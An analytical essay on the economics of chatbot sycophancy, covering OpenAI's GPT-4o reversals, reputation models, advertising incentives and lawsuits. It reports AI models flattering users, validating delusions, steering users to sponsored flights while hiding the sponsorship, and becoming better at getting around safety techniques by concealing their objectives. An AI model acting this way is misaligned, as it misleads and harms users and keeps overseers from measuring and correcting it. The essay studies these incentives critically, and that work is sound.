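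Many protesters also objected to how OpenAI made the change. Users' rights came up in 27.7% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice, compared with 14.9% of other posts, while the language of friendship and grief was about as common in both groups. OpenAI might have faced a smaller protest if it had kept GPT-4o available, even with a less flattering model as the default.

Altman soon relented, writing on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o". Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* says OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, while Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, says it took days. Only paying subscribers got the model back. OpenAI later explained that some of them needed more time to move their work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

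Economists distinguish between dissatisfied customers who leave and those who stay and complain. Lai found few posts about moving to another service. Many protesters believed that their companion existed only inside GPT-4o, so a rival's chatbot could not replace it. Their complaints in August influenced OpenAI without a mass departure, as the ridicule of HH had, but this time the protesters wanted the warmer model back.

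In September, OpenAI began to switch to other models during some sensitive conversations, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. This allowed it to keep the subscribers who wanted GPT-4o while withholding the model when it seemed most risky. The switching became another grievance for the protesters, who said that OpenAI had done it without notice or consent.

### Code Orange

In October, Turley sent an urgent message to all employees declaring a "Code Orange", the same alert the company had used for sycophancy a few months earlier. He wrote that OpenAI was facing "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

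The pressure came largely from Google. Google had released a popular image generator a few weeks after GPT-5's launch, and its Gemini app had briefly overtaken ChatGPT at the top of the app store. OpenAI had also signed deals for up to $1.4 trillion of computing infrastructure, which it could pay for only if it kept growing.

That month Altman said OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Users could choose personalities such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", and later models had separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Altman had already called for more "per-user customization of model personality" in response to GPT-5's launch, Futurism reported.

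OpenAI says it combines user feedback with expert review so that ChatGPT can be warm without being overly agreeable. In October it also reported that changes to GPT-5 had led to 65% fewer replies that fell short of its mental health guidelines. The company was trying to restore the part of GPT-4o's appeal that it considered safe. Personality menus also reduce the risk of embarrassment, since a user who has chosen an enthusiastic chatbot is less likely to complain online about its enthusiasm.

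In December, after Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena, Altman declared a "code red". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he delayed other projects to focus on ChatGPT. According to the Journal report that Low reproduces, Altman called in a memo for "better use of user signals" and said OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena. He also asked for more personalisation.

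Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* took this to mean more engagement, even if that led to more sycophancy. The memo contained no request for flattery, and OpenAI says it has adjusted training so that user feedback cannot have too much influence. But the company was again relying on the kind of data that had made GPT-4o sycophantic, this time because a competitor was winning users' votes.

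### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that its newer models now offered the warmth users had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* adds that, according to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer models.

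Altman had promised in October to keep GPT-4o available to paying adults. The 0.1% figure may explain why OpenAI could break that promise without much harm to its business. But it is a poor measure of how popular the model would have been as a free option, because since August only subscribers had been able to use it, and they had to select it themselves. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that 0.1% meant about 100,000 people a day, while The Decoder said it could be hundreds of thousands.

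More than 20,000 people signed petitions against GPT-4o's retirement. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, said the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, said her AI companion made her feel understood, and feared that the shutdown could lead to suicides. In a press release, the #keep4o community rejected the description of the model as "excessively flattering" and said people relied on it for professional, creative and clinical stability.

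Wu collected 61,846 posts with the #keep4o hashtag, written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Activity peaked around the retirement, but this time the protest did not bring the model back. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, and 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its replies. Another 29% appealed to users' rights, and 28% said that no other model was an adequate replacement. A post could count towards two reasons.

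Business customers had longer to adapt. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that business and education customers could use GPT-4o in their own customised chatbots until 3 April. On 17 February, developers lost the API version that had followed ChatGPT's updates, but they kept the dated versions. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that OpenAI would end the oldest dated version on 23 October. It also reported that campaigners were asking the company to publish the model's weights, the numbers that would let others run it. The remaining versions are due to close on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

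These extensions gave businesses time to replace software built on GPT-4o, so they are not evidence that businesses wanted flattery. But they meant that businesses, which one might expect to reject a sycophantic model, were among the last customers to lose access to it.

### Pressure in both directions

The changes differed in who pressed for them and in how quickly OpenAI responded:

| Date | OpenAI's decision | Main pressure | Direction | Speed |
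|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Releases HH | Users' votes and return visits | More flattery | Immediately after testing |
| April 2025 | Withdraws HH | Public ridicule | Less flattery | Within five days |
| August 2025 | Replaces GPT-4o with GPT-5 | Reports of harm, staff's safety work | Less flattery | More than three months after HH |
| August 2025 | Restores GPT-4o for subscribers | Protest by users | More warmth and flattery | Within days |
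| October to December 2025 | Adds friendlier personalities, seeks more use of user signals | Competition for users | More warmth | Two to four months after GPT-5's launch |
| February 2026 | Retires GPT-4o | Concern about harm, low use | Less flattery | Six months after the first attempt |

Only the release of HH fits a simple account of conversation-level selection. OpenAI considered its overall position when making the other decisions, some of which favoured a warmer or more flattering product. It responded fastest to public outcries, both when people laughed at a flattering model and when they grieved for the loss of one. Harm to a minority of users was harder to see, and OpenAI took months to act on it.

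The two-company example already allowed for this, because the bonus *b* that flattery earned in chats also raised the average fitness of the whole company. For OpenAI, *b* is the daily users and the subscriptions and investment they bring, and *c* is the damage from ridicule, lawsuits and lost trust. HH suddenly made that damage visible, but by October the company was more worried about losing users to Google.

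Competition could push OpenAI away from flattery if it came mainly from rivals that sell to businesses, because programmers need working code more than praise. During 2026 Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue, largely through its coding tool. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) put annualised revenue at more than $65 billion for Anthropic and about $40 billion for OpenAI. CTech reported that Fidji Simo, who led OpenAI's product work, told employees to treat Anthropic's progress as a wake-up call and win back developers and business customers. But no published account links this shift to a decision about flattery. In the documented decisions of 2025, the competition that mattered was for consumers' attention, which gave OpenAI a reason to make ChatGPT warmer.

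## When does a company lose more from flattery than it gains?

In late 2025 OpenAI was losing ground to Google, and a warmer ChatGPT looked like one way to win users back. A company that takes this approach gains customers now but may lose others later if its product becomes known for flattery. Long before chatbots, economists studied the same choice among sellers who can save money by quietly lowering the quality of their goods.

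### Why a seller keeps quality up

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler (1981) argued that repeat business can keep a seller honest even if no court could enforce the promise of quality. Suppose a baker could save £200 once by using bad flour, after which the customers would never return. If those customers bring in £20 a week above costs, the lost profit exceeds the saving after ten weeks. If the baker only breaks even on them, their leaving doesn't reduce profit, so cheating pays. Reliable quality therefore needs a price above cost, and the extra profit acts as a bond that the seller forfeits by cheating.

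Klein and Leffler argued that when high profits attract rivals, sellers compete by spending on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as brand advertising, rather than by charging less. Carl Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, treated the extra profit as the return on an earlier sacrifice, because a new seller must offer good products at the price of bad ones until buyers learn the difference. The longer buyers take to notice a fall in quality, the more a seller can gain by cheating, and the larger the premium must be to prevent it.

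### The condition for restraint

Trust-sensitive profit, θ (theta), is the share of its profit that a company would lose if its product became known as flattering or manipulative. The company earns a profit of *R* in each period, and flattery adds *g*. In each period, the public finds out with probability *q*. The company then stops flattering and loses θ*R* in every later period. It discounts the future by a factor of δ (delta), so £1 in the next period is worth £δ today.

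Losing £1 in every later period costs δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which adds up to δ / (1 − δ). If δ is 0.9, that is £9. One more period of flattery therefore earns *g* and has an expected cost of *q* × θ*R* × δ / (1 − δ). Restraint pays if

g/R ≤ δ × q × θ / (1 − δ)

Comparing a single period is enough, because a company that nobody has caught faces the same choice again in the next one.

Suppose two companies each earn £100 million a period, and flattery would add £10 million. Let the discount factor δ be 0.9 and the chance of exposure *q* be 0.05. One company sells to hospitals and law firms and would lose 80% of its profit if exposed. That is £80 million a period, or £720 million in today's money, so a 5% chance of losing it has an expected cost of £36 million. This is more than the £10 million gain, so the company does better without flattery. The other company runs an entertainment chatbot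 and would lose only 10% of its profit, which makes the expected cost £4.5 million, so flattery pays. Flattery would have to add more than 36% to the first company's profit to be worthwhile, compared with 4.5% for the second.

The limit rises and falls in proportion to the chance of exposure:

| Chance of exposure per period | Largest gain refused if θ is 80% | Largest gain refused if θ is 10% |
|---|---|---|
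| 0.5% | 3.6% | 0.45% |
| 5% | 36% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 360% | 45% |

These numbers are invented, and some of the assumptions behind them favour restraint. At a 5% chance of exposure, the limits are 36% and 4.5%. They would fall to about 12% and 1.5% if the lost customers came back after four periods, or to about 25% and 3% if those customers stayed away but the company went on flattering the rest after exposure and kept the gain. For a less patient company, with δ at 0.8, the limits would be 16% and 2%.

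A company with thin profits is also more likely to flatter, because *g* is the gain from flattery as a share of profit, *R*. If flattery adds £3 million to a profit of £30 million, the gain is 10%, and the hospital supplier chooses not to flatter. If a price war cuts the profit to £5 million, the same £3 million is a 60% gain, and the supplier chooses to flatter. AI companies do compete on price. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, Anthropic estimated that price reductions lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

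### Who would find out?

Buyers can judge some goods, such as shirts, before paying, and others, such as restaurant meals, only after trying them. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni described a third kind, credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after use. For example, if a mechanic replaces a part that was working, the car runs well afterwards, so the driver cannot tell that the repair was unnecessary.

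Chatbots' advice can be any of these. A programmer whose assistant wrongly approves a piece of code may find out within minutes, when the code fails its tests. The bread seller finds out when the accounts come in. But someone told they were right in a quarrel never sees what would have happened if they had apologised. Personal advice is often a credence good, and the experiments showed the clearest preference for agreement there.

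*AI Chatbots and Trust*, by the security specialist Schneier, gives an example from the study by Cheng and colleagues. A user asked about deceiving a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this unconventional but said it seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. The measured wording makes the reply look like analysis. Schneier calls such flattery a design decision and blames the companies' pursuit of profit.

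Some users notice when a chatbot flatters them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, written in the second half of 2025. Some people gave the chatbot business ideas they knew to be weak, and it approved them. Others put the same question to a rival model, or noticed that ChatGPT reversed its answer when they reworded the question. These tests take effort and often require users to already know the answer, but people asking for advice usually don't. The researchers found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so the sample cannot show how many users notice it.

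With enough users, somebody always notices the flattery. If one user in 100,000 noticed it each month, a chatbot with a billion users would have 10,000 who did. The company loses money only when these users convince other customers that the chatbot flatters. A screenshot of ChatGPT praising a plan to sell excrement on a stick needs no explanation, but to show that a chatbot takes the user's side slightly too often, a critic needs thousands of conversations and an independent standard, such as the verdicts of a Reddit forum. Researchers who publish such comparisons raise *q* for every company they test.

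The chance of exposure therefore depends on how strongly a chatbot flatters. Suppose mild flattery adds 3% to profit with a 1% chance of exposure per period, and strong flattery adds 5% with a 20% chance. To break even, the entertainment company needs mild flattery to add 0.9% and strong flattery to add 18%, so it makes money from mild flattery and would lose money from strong flattery. The hospital supplier needs 7.2% from mild flattery and even more from strong flattery, so it avoids both. OpenAI replaced HH with the less conspicuous GG, which resembles the entertainment company's choice, although OpenAI also had technical reasons for keeping GG.

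### Whose money would leave?

Anthropic depends mostly on large customers. According to Sacra, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and together they provided 74% of revenue. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the number of such customers a year earlier at 950. About 40 million smaller customers provided the remaining 26%. Some of those are small businesses, so consumers must have provided less than 26%.

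These customers could leave quickly. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that usage-based sales supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year and that much of its revenue comes without long-term commitments. At the end of September, customers had contracted to pay $13.8 billion that Anthropic had not yet recognised as revenue, less than the $17 billion it took in during the third quarter. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue over nine months, so a few purchasing decisions could do serious damage.

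OpenAI's revenue has also shifted toward businesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT* reports that consumers provided 60% of revenue and businesses 40% at the start of 2026, and that businesses took the lead months earlier than planned. In November, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said businesses provided more than half of revenue, according to Sina's *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (2026).

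Revenue from businesses is only a rough guide to trust-sensitive profit, since businesses may not care about flattery. Their known reasons for switching are mostly cost and performance. Sacra says companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work to whichever has the better model for the task. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, in which 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%, and warns that companies may spend less on Claude as a result. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) attributes the slowdown in Anthropic's quarterly growth from 144% to 47% partly to a run of unpopular models and a strong rival from OpenAI. Spellbook, a legal software firm, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began to compete with it.

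These customers left over bad results, high prices or a conflict of interest, not flattery. Flattery would matter to them if it produced bad results, as when a coding assistant approves a faulty design because the programmer proposed it. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says that failures by AI models could damage businesses' trust, but he means systems that act on their own inside a company's computers. A business has less reason to care whether the same model overpraises a teenager's poem.

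An example shows how much the mix of customers could matter. Suppose that exposure would drive away 30% of the profit from businesses and 5% of the profit from consumers. With δ and *q* as before, the limits are:

| Share of profit from businesses | Trust-sensitive profit (θ) | Largest gain refused |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25% | 11% |
| 50% | 17.5% | 8% |
| None | 5% | 2% |

A company with both kinds of customer can also sell a blunt model to businesses and a flattering one to consumers. If the businesses don't hold the consumer product against it, only the consumers' 5% is at risk. OpenAI already offered businesses versions of GPT-4o that stayed the same while it kept changing the one in ChatGPT. Business revenue therefore gives a company a reason to limit flattery in its consumer chatbot only if a scandal over the chatbot would also drive away businesses.

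For some developers, the money at risk is smaller or harder to identify. Google earns most of its revenue from advertising and can build Gemini into Search, Android and Chrome, where even users who distrust it will come across it. xAI's parent, SpaceX, also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, and those customers have little reason to care how Grok talks. Makers of companion apps sell mainly to people looking for warmth, so news that their chatbots behave like devoted friends would surprise few people, although news that they manipulate people who try to leave might.

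### What does flattery earn?

A large rise in engagement can be worth little to a company that charges a flat monthly fee. The company pays for the computing behind each extra conversation, and profits only if the conversation makes the user more likely to keep subscribing. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and costs $8 a month to serve, and 5% of subscribers cancel each month. The average subscriber stays 20 months and yields $240 after that cost. If flattery cuts cancellations to 4.5%, the average stay rises by 11%, to 22.2 months. But if subscribers also chat more and cost $9 a month to serve, each yields $244, a gain of less than 2%.

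The mix of customers affects *g* as well as θ. Subscriptions made up 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so if flattery raised subscription revenue by 10%, total revenue would rise by 2.1%. A company that sold only subscriptions would see its total revenue rise by the full 10%. If profit changed in proportion to revenue, Anthropic would refuse the gain if exposure cost it at least 5% of its profit, while the subscription company would refuse only if exposure cost it at least 22%.

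Usage-based pricing gives Anthropic an incentive to make Claude wordy rather than flattering. Businesses pay for each unit of text that Claude reads or writes, so Anthropic would earn more if Claude prolonged its work. Businesses complaining about their AI bills are likely to check for unnecessary work.

Advertising rewards engagement more directly, because each extra conversation is another chance to show an advert. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that adverts in ChatGPT were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after launch, and said they helped pay for the free version. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reported that the rate was $3 billion by early December, up from $2 billion before the holiday season. That figure followed the Cyber Monday shopping peak, so it may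 not last. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reported that some agencies doubt the adverts work.

For now, OpenAI would earn little extra advertising revenue from flattery. Advertising revenue of $3 billion a year comes to less than $3 for each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users, compared with $240 a year from a subscriber who pays $20 a month. If flattery made people use ChatGPT 10% more and advertising revenue grew by the same proportion, OpenAI would earn another $300 million a year. That is less than 1% of its total revenue, which had reached an annual rate of $40 billion by the summer. But advertising revenue tripled in about three months, and the incentive to flatter users grows with it.

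Besides users' attention, advertisers may also want chatbots to recommend their products. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models act as flight-booking assistants. They asked the models to give priority to airlines that paid the booking company a commission, but left them free to decide. Each user could choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

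Many of the models also did not disclose the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 left it out in 89% of cases, and Claude 4.5 Opus, which favoured sponsors less often, left it out in 98%. The experiment tested bias towards advertisers, not flattery, but the two could reinforce each other, because a user who trusts a flattering chatbot to be impartial has less reason to question its recommendations. When OpenAI introduced adverts, it promised that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers. That promise would be easy to break, since a single suggestion in the instructions changed what most models recommended in the flight experiment.

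Companion products stand to gain the most from attachment because their customers pay for the relationship, and few of these products have business customers who might object. A tactic such as hinting at one more thing when a user says goodbye would be even more profitable in an app that earned advertising revenue for each minute of use.

### What Google learned from its adverts

Flattery might also cost a company money without any scandal, if users gradually lose interest. Google found something similar with its search adverts, and *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how it measured whether adverts changed users' later behaviour. An ordinary A/B test shows that more adverts bring more clicks, but it doesn't separate the effect of the extra adverts from any change in the users themselves.

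The researchers showed two groups of users different adverts for an extended period, then showed both groups the same ones, so any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what the users had learned. People who had seen poor adverts had become less likely to click on any advert, which the researchers called ads blindness, while those who had seen good adverts had become more likely to click.

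Suppose, with invented numbers, that extra adverts immediately raise clicks by 10% but make users 12% less likely to click on any advert later. Clicks eventually fall by 3.2% (1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968), even though the A/B test showed a 10% rise. Google used its research on this effect to give advert quality more weight in its ad auctions, and halved the number of adverts in its mobile search results.

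For Google, *g* was positive in the short run and negative in the long run, so the company had a reason to hold back even if nobody outside it complained. A chatbot company could run the same kind of test by giving one group a more flattering model for several months, then giving everyone the same model and comparing how often each group returns. None of the chatbot experiments described earlier did this.

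Flattery could end up either helping or hurting a company. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's extra enjoyment of a warm chatbot faded over a month, much as clicks on poor Google adverts did, but their attachment grew. Google's users could also learn from the adverts because a click soon showed them whether the page was any good, whereas someone who receives flattering advice about a quarrel gets no such feedback.

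### What makes a promise costly to break?

In its constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, Anthropic tells the model to avoid sycophancy and not to foster engagement or reliance that doesn't serve the user's real interests. Claude should be engaging only in the way that "a trusted person who cares about our wellbeing" is. OpenAI has described its aim as "healthy engagement", which doesn't specify how much use is too much.

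Such promises are easy to make. By Klein and Leffler's reasoning, a promise is credible when breaking it would destroy something valuable, which requires customers to notice the breach. Anthropic's pledge to keep Claude free of adverts meets both conditions. The company advertised the pledge during the Super Bowl, and anyone who saw an advert in Claude would know that Anthropic had broken it. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no advertising revenue in the company's prospectus and no sign of plans for any. A promise not to flatter is much harder to check, because Anthropic could break it slowly, or without realising, and most users would not notice.

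The constitution affects the product because Anthropic uses it in training, but the company still decides which failures to fix first. ThePrint reports that Claude sometimes tells people what they want to hear when they ask for tarot or astrology readings, and that Anthropic has not made this a priority because spirituality accounts for less than 5% of conversations in which people seek guidance. Relationship advice, where Claude also flatters, is about three times as common. Fixing the most common failures first may be a good use of staff, but it will leave flattery in place where few people would report it.

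A company can also build restraint into its legal structure. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, the company is a public benefit corporation and must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. A special share held by the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

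This structure makes it hard for impatient investors to demand more engagement, which means a higher δ in the condition. But it does not require the founders to use their freedom from that pressure to curb flattery. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and thinks the company is playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety.

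Anthropic gives up some revenue to enforce its rules. It estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and it loses that revenue when it removes them. But flattering a paying customer breaks no rule that the customer agreed to, and the customer is usually pleased.

### Insurers and investors

Insurance can weaken or strengthen a company's financial reason to limit flattery. If an insurer charges every chatbot company the same premium, a company keeps the gain from flattery while the insurer pays for part of the harm. If the premium rose with measured flattery, the company would pay more each year its chatbot flattered users, whether or not the public found out. If an insurer refuses to cover AI, the company or its business customers bear the whole loss, and those customers have more reason to test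 what they buy.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from certain liability policies. Exclusions this broad would apply equally to honest and flattering chatbots, so they would not reward a company for flattering less. Franzen notes that Anthropic also does not know whether the limits on liability in its own contracts will protect it if an AI system makes a serious mistake.

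A company's share price reflects the profits investors expect, so the prospect of future losses can lower it immediately. Tully reports that investors expected to value Anthropic at $1.8 to $2 trillion. A scandal that lowered that value by 1% would cost shareholders at least $18 billion, so a 5% chance of one amounts to an expected loss of at least $0.9 billion. Anthropic's subscriptions bring in about $9 billion a year. If flattery increased that by 10%, it would add about $0.9 billion in annual revenue, before costs. Even a small drop in the company's value could therefore cancel a year's gain from flattering subscribers.

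But investors may also reward fast growth. OpenAI expects to be ready for a stock-market listing in 2027, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the company wants employees to focus on short-term revenue instead of adding users. This could reduce the temptation to flatter free ChatGPT users, since they bring in little money. But focusing on short-term revenue also puts more weight on the present, which lowers δ and makes a distant loss of reputation count for less.

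Investors also rely on the company to find its own faults. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic added that its ability to measure how well the models are aligned "may decline as a result". If it does, Anthropic could underestimate both how much its models flatter and how likely the public is to find out.

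## What do courts and regulators add?

A chatbot can please almost all of its users and still seriously harm a few. Most customers never see that harm, so the company may keep its reputation. But an injured person can sue, and the company has to defend the design that all its users rely on.

### Rare cases among many users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, with some overlap. The figures do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms, since people who never use a chatbot can have them too.

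An ordinary user test would probably miss a change in such rare cases. Among 10,000 users, about seven would show signs of psychosis or mania. If a new version raised the number to ten or eleven, the company could not tell the increase from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase, it would need about 112,000 users on each version.

OpenAI could easily find that many users, but it would also need to identify the real cases among them. Suppose a detector finds 90% of real cases and wrongly flags one healthy user in 1,000. Among 10,000 users, it would flag about six real cases and ten false ones. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve. Georgetown Law's *What Would It Take for AI Companies to Reduce AI Sycophancy Risks?* (2025) criticises the company for not describing its method in detail or committing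 to regular updates.

Even very rare harm can be expensive. Suppose one in 10,000 of those 560,000 people was harmed badly enough to sue, and each lawsuit cost OpenAI $10 million. The 56 lawsuits, about one for every 14 million weekly users, would cost $560 million, or 70 cents per weekly user. Flattery that earned less than that per user would lose money.

### How agreement can produce false certainty

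Plaintiffs have to show that the chatbot contributed to the harm. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes one way a chatbot could do so. In its mathematical model, a user is unsure which of two claims is true, such as that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous.

In each round of conversation, the user voices one of the two opinions, with a probability equal to their current belief in it. The chatbot sees two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever evidence best supports the opinion the user just voiced, inventing it if necessary. The user assumes the chatbot is impartial and revises their belief by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to learn from evidence.

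Suppose vaccines are safe, but an unsure user tells a chatbot they may be dangerous. The chatbot replies with a report of a severe reaction. The user thinks such a report is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe (60% against 40%), so their belief in the danger rises from 50% to 60%. This makes them more likely to voice the worry again, and the chatbot supports it again. Once the reports of danger outnumber the reports of safety by 12, the user is over 99% certain that vaccines are dangerous.

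Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, users almost never became 99% certain of the false claim. The risk was significantly higher when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and half of the users became that certain when every reply was.

Preventing the chatbot from making things up reduced the risk but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to mention. At least one of the two pieces of evidence points the wrong way in 64% of rounds, so a truthful sycophant can support a user's false opinion that often, whereas an impartial chatbot would do so in 40% of rounds.

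Warning users helped more. Users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic, and who kept judging how sycophantic it was, became falsely certain in fewer than 2% of conversations. But when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, they were still at greater risk than with an impartial chatbot. Above that level the risk fell because the flattery became easier to notice. Warned users did worse with a truthful sycophant than with one that invented evidence, probably because selective facts are harder to detect.

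The simulated users cannot ask a friend or a doctor, and they have no history of mental illness. The model therefore shows that flattery can mislead even a perfectly rational person, but it does not measure how often flattery misleads real people. In court, this result weakens the argument that only irrational users could be misled.

### Lawsuits by families

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after becoming deeply attached to one of the app's characters. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, including claims that the app's design was defective, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and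 other families in January 2026. They did not disclose the terms, and no jury ruled on the claims.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT was a defective product that was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that Adam had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

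Seven more lawsuits followed that month. Crowell & Moring's *California Cases to Watch in 2026* says they accuse OpenAI of knowingly releasing a sycophantic, manipulative and addictive version of the chatbot. In February 2026 a California court brought 12 cases together under one judge, National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* reports. By December, 33 cases were pending, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

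A newer case concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and used dark statements to keep his son engaged. By then OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so the litigation extends beyond the model that made sycophancy notorious.

The San Francisco cases depend partly on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can rely on strict liability, which means they must show that a defect caused the harm but not that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which strict liability would not cover. The families reply that designing it to favour emotional intimacy over safety made it defective.

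Agreement is central to another lawsuit, which a federal court allowed to proceed in April 2026. It concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports the allegation that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him. If that is true, the chatbot agreed with a user's false belief, but the plaintiffs still have to prove that the killing would not have happened without the chatbot.

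In a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI also told the court that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### Lawsuits by states

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, over similar safety concerns. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed coordinated lawsuits in their own courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states say OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence.

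The states' main claim is that OpenAI deceived the public about safety. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states treat sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and dependence. Flattery is therefore part of the evidence, not the alleged offence. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and failing to control AI agents that acted against users' intentions.

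A state attorney general can demand a company's internal records and compare them with its public statements, which makes promises riskier. But the company could reduce its legal risk by promising less, without changing its chatbot.

OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and will keep improving them. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger safeguards. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports the company's further claims that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity. An average is weak evidence about the heaviest users, who are the most likely to appear in court.

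Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the complaints may predate the version for teenagers. The states doubt that the current product is any safer, and the watchdog Common Sense Media found that some of the product's protections did not work as intended. Forty-two states, led by New York, are also investigating OpenAI over product safety and privacy.

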